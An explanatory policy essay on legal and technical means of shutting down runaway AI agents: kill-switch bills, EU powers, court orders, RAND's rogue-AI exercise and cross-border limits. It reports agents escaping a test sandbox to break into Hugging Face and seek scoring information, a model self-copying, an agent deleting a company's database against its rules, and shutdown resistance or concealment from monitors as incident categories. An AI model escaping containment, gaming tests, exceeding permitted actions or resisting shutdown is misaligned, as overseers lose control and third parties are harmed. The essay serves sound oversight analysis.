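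Vermeer's doubts about a shutdown depend partly on how clever he assumes the AI to be. An agent like Guan and colleagues' worm, which failed in more than half of its attempts to exploit a flaw, might not be able to build its own routes around a broken network. A shutdown might work better against such an agent, but it could hardly do enough damage to justify one.

Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could spread to combat a rogue AI. One, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

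Welchia, the worm that deleted Blaster but jammed networks, was a crude hunter of this kind. A modern version would have a harder job because its target could adapt. Vermeer sees a conflict between making a hunter independent enough to win and keeping it under human control. The hunter could carry an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter's main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

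Vermeer thinks counter-AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. He concludes that the three options are not a reliable solution, even in combination, and that prevention therefore matters most.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better whenever authorities can identify specific targets. Authorities could identify the targets if an agent were confined to a few known machines, whether or not its weights were open. He also argues that countries and companies that had planned together could respond locally and quickly, without a global measure.

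## Who may order a shutdown

Switching off one data centre or closing one account would do far less damage than any of Vermeer's global measures, but whoever does it needs the legal right to. That right can come from a contract, a court, or a law giving officials emergency powers.

### Contract, court order and emergency power

A company's terms of service usually let it cut off its own customers without asking anyone. It can act within minutes, whatever country the customer is in. But outsiders can't use those terms to make it act, and the terms give it no control over the customer's other suppliers.

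A court can compel an unwilling company to act, and one order can cover several companies. The order against 3FN, for example, covered both data centres and carriers. Somebody first has to bring a case and persuade a judge that the law supports it. In urgent cases a judge may rule within a day or so, sometimes without hearing the other side.

Under an emergency power, an official orders the shutdown and the courts review the order later. This is the quickest way to compel a company that won't act, but a mistaken order can do damage before a judge reviews it.

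In the malware cases, the carriers that dropped McColo acted under their contracts, and most of the registries that blocked Conficker's domain names volunteered. Courts approved the disconnection of 3FN, the stop command for Coreflood and the later removals under Rule 41. No official in these cases is known to have used an emergency power to make a company cut something off. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 came closer, but it rested on export law, which controls who may receive a technology.

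### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would create an emergency power made for AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. Within 90 days of its becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to issue rules requiring the largest AI companies to be able to do four things:

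- stop inference on a model
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk
- shut the model down

Suspending one account would be the most useful of these against a customer's runaway agent, because other customers could keep working. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version.

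The bill covers a company that meets three conditions. The company operates an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It offers that system to others through an API or hosted service. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. DHS would revise these definitions every year.

DHS could give an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

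- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

Only the category for deaths and economic damage requires any harm. All four exclude whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

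### From the order to the appeal

An order would go through these steps.

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, decides that an incident has occurred, and orders the company to take proportionate action.
2. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating records, tells users as far as it can, and reports back.
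3. DHS checks by audit, inspection or other means that the company has complied. It also sends Congress a report.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

The appeal rules favour a fast shutdown. A company that obeyed a mistaken order and petitioned at the last moment could wait a week for an answer from the official who gave the order. The bill doesn't say whether the court could suspend the order during its review, though federal appeals courts normally can.

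A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking other parts of the law. A company that barely met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the $20 million maximum would be roughly 15 times its daily income. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily income. DHS would have to hold a hearing before imposing a penalty.

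One clause could weaken the duty to keep a working off switch, because under it a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause could let a company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency escape a penalty by repairing it afterwards.

### The Hugging Face agents and the testing exclusion

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind two recent incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face and the June order to Anthropic. The bill's text doesn't support this claim for either incident.

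OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the exclusion probably applies. One could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI was still running ExploitGym throughout the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt and notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI hadn't released the model that most of the agents used. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, which may explain the poor fit.

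Even without the exclusion, an order would have come late. Until 20 July nobody knew which company to send it to, and by then OpenAI had started stopping the runs itself. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report this one, six days after it stopped the last version of the model it had missed.

The June order concerned the capabilities of two Anthropic models, whose hacking abilities Lieu's office describes as too advanced. An ability isn't a covered incident until the system uses it, so DHS would have had no grounds for an order unless one of the four kinds of incident had also occurred.

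### Copies that no covered company runs

The bill also does little about open-weight models. If an operator downloads a model and runs it on rented GPUs for his own use, he doesn't offer it to anyone and earns far less than $500 million from it. An order to the developer, or to a large inference service that sells the same model, wouldn't affect his copy.

Many open models would also fall below the cost condition. The number of operations that a budget *B* buys is roughly

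$$C = \frac{B}{p} \times 3600 \times r$$

where *p* is the hourly price of a GPU and *r* is the number of operations it completes per second. At $3 an hour for an H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of its test runs, would need some 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Developers of such models have usually reported tens of trillions, so this one very probably falls well short. DHS would have to consider how companies release their weights when it revised the definitions, but no definition would give it a provider to call when there isn't one.

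### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day in July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a rival House bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put the Department of Commerce in charge. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $210 million at the prices used above.

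The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of such a model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security | Commerce |
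| What has to be shown | An incident has occurred | A catastrophe is imminent |
| Unreleased models | Probably outside the bill | Included |
| How long an order lasts | No limit stated | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, renewable on a new finding |
| First appeal | To the Secretary who gave the order | At a hearing where the Secretary has to justify the order |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and prosecution if wilful |

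The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering the Hugging Face break-in. It requires developers to report any loss of control over a model as an incident, and its exception for tests applies only to models that deceive their developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary by a non-lawyer, concludes that any escape from a testing sandbox would count. That seems right for reporting, but an order to stop would still require an imminent catastrophe. Commerce would have had trouble showing that agents looking for information about a test's scoring program posed one.

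The two powers would also conflict. According to Trahan's summary, Commerce's power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company that received an order from DHS could argue in court that DHS no longer had the authority to give it.

### The bills in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by the start of December. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted to pass it before the Congress ended on 3 January, when unpassed bills lapse.

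His prospects may improve in the new Congress, where he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, who won a majority in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for AI safety laws but notes that Republicans still hold the White House. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

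On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance a different kill-switch bill, his AI Emergency Button Act. Any one senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called it imperfect but necessary. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the bill would have required a switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but left companies to decide when to use it. Blocking it therefore did not settle whether the government may order a shutdown.

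California Governor Gavin Newsom has proposed letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 18 November 2026). The power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The legislature would first have to pass a law.

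### Mistakes, misuse and the services that depend on a model

The sponsors argue that no law guarantees that a company can shut down its most powerful models or clearly specifies who may order a shutdown. Lieu's office complains that the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. This is a strong argument for a clear procedure. A law that let officials choose among several measures might have spared most of Anthropic's users the loss of both models.

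Paul objected in September that AI will soon be part of most of the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under Lieu's bill they wouldn't, because the duty falls on the company that sells the model. But if the prescription software uses that model, it stops when the model does. The bill requires the company to notify users only as far as practicable, and doesn't require a warning before the shutdown. DHS would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules, which may help a power station more than a small clinic.

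How much a mistake costs depends on how broad the order is. If an order costs users *c* a day for *d* days, and would prevent harm *H* if the danger is real, it is worth giving when the probability of real danger exceeds

$$p = \frac{c\,d}{H}$$

Suppose a full shutdown would cost users $50 million a day and last the seven days it might take to get an answer from the Secretary, and the threatened harm is $1 billion. Officials would need to be at least 35% sure of the harm to justify the $350 million cost. If suspending one account for those seven days, at $10,000 a day, would prevent the same harm, a chance of less than one in ten thousand would be enough. The strongest reply to worries about error is therefore to identify the account, which again depends on tracing the agent.

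The risk of misuse comes mostly from the definition of loss of control, which includes a system that disobeys its operator in any "high-stakes context". The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke its written rules and might qualify, although it harmed only one small company and its customers. Incidents like that are common enough that a Secretary who wanted to punish an AI company could probably find one. The order would still have to be proportionate, and Congress and the court would see the reasons for it. But the lack of an expiry date is a weakness, and the FRONTIER Act's time limits and burden of proof on the government would be worth copying.

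### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the model away from those who already have it. The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found.

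The Act calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum daily penalty in Lieu's American bill.

These powers suit a dangerous product better than an agent that is already loose. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, though it can shorten this in urgent cases. It can also open a dialogue and accept binding promises instead. The Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face agents either. The Commission could ask the developer of an open-weight model to stop offering the file in Europe, but a recall wouldn't remove copies that people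 chose to keep.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, the companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may help a company notice a misbehaving agent sooner, but it gives nobody outside the company the right to have it stopped.

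### Who can order the other suppliers to act

An agent also depends on cloud accounts, money and credentials, which the new laws and proposals hardly touch.

| Source of authority | Who can give the order | Who has to obey | Cloud, payment and identity companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security | Large sellers of access to expensive models | Only a cloud company that sells such a model, and only for that model |
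| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce | Developers of very large models | Only if they develop one |
| California's proposal | State officials | Large developers | No direct order; developers would plan with cloud companies |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Only if they provide one |
| White House accord | Nobody | Nobody; six companies made promises | No |
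| Court order | A judge | Companies within the court's reach | Yes |
| Contract | Each company | Its own customers | Yes, each for itself |

The California plan goes furthest. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says that developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and that independent experts would test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The newspaper adds that the state's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

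The emergency powers thus cover model providers, which cannot help stop a self-hosted agent, but not most of the companies that could still hinder one. To make a cloud company suspend the agent's account, officials would have to rely on the company's terms of service or go to court. American sanctions law can force banks and stablecoin issuers to freeze money, as it did with Tornado Cash, but officials normally have to name a foreign person or organisation first, and with a runaway agent they may not know whom to name.

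### RAND's exercise with a rogue AI

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, to find out what American officials would want in such a crisis. In each two-hour session, participants played the president's senior national security officials while a facilitator led the discussion. They needed no preparation. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

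In the first turn, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power supplies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

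In all four sessions, participants tried to work out who was behind the attack before choosing a response. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces in case China also moved against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The government could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so acting on a wrong guess would have ruled out the right response.

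Participants suggested measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Participants also wanted to shut down particular machines rather than everything at once, but they didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could shut down machines selectively. They expected to need help from the manufacturers, many of them abroad. Some thought the shutdown switches would have to be physical, since an attacker that controlled a machine's software could disable a software switch. In two sessions, participants worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. Other requests included backup systems for finance, food and health care, a quick way to analyse an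 unfamiliar AI model, and a private channel to China set up in advance.

An exercise like this can show which questions people ask under pressure, what they find they lack and which of their plans conflict, but not how likely the crisis is or whether the proposed measures would work. Participants emphasized attribution partly because RAND withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and asked them to discuss it. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, since participants worked that out themselves. RAND planned further sessions in which participants might be able to trace the attack quickly, which would test how much that helps.

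The scenario is also far more extreme than one in which an agent does harm while carrying out a task. Attribution mattered at Hugging Face too, but there it meant identifying which company to call.

### Across borders

No government, court or international body has authority over every company an agent may depend on. Suppose an agent uses an American company's model, runs its program on a rented server in Finland, keeps its money at an exchange in Singapore and is attacking a hospital in Brazil. A Brazilian judge can order the hospital's internet provider to block the agent's address, but would normally need help from three other countries to reach the agent's suppliers. If Lieu's bill were law, DHS could order the American company to stop answering the agent, but it couldn't order the Finnish company to switch off the server.

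The Kill Switch Act lets DHS investigate abroad only as far as other laws allow. Its definition of a covered company doesn't mention nationality, so it could apply to a Chinese company that sells a large model. But DHS could collect a penalty only from companies with money or business within its reach.

A government's order to a domestic company can have effects abroad, as Anthropic's customers around the world found in June. This gives the United States unusual power over agents that use American models. It also gives other governments a reason not to let their hospitals and banks depend on those models, and gives an agent's operator a reason to choose a model from another country.

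International agreements mostly help investigators. About 80 countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members keep contact points open day and night and can ask one another to preserve computer data. The convention doesn't let one member order a shutdown in another. The police operations against QakBot and PlugX needed separate cooperation from each participating country, and the organisers had months to arrange it.

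Contracts work faster across borders than any of these laws. The Finnish company can suspend the server under its own terms of service as soon as the Brazilian hospital sends convincing evidence, and the American company can close the account the same hour. Neither needs a treaty or a judge, but either may refuse or take days to read the hospital's message.
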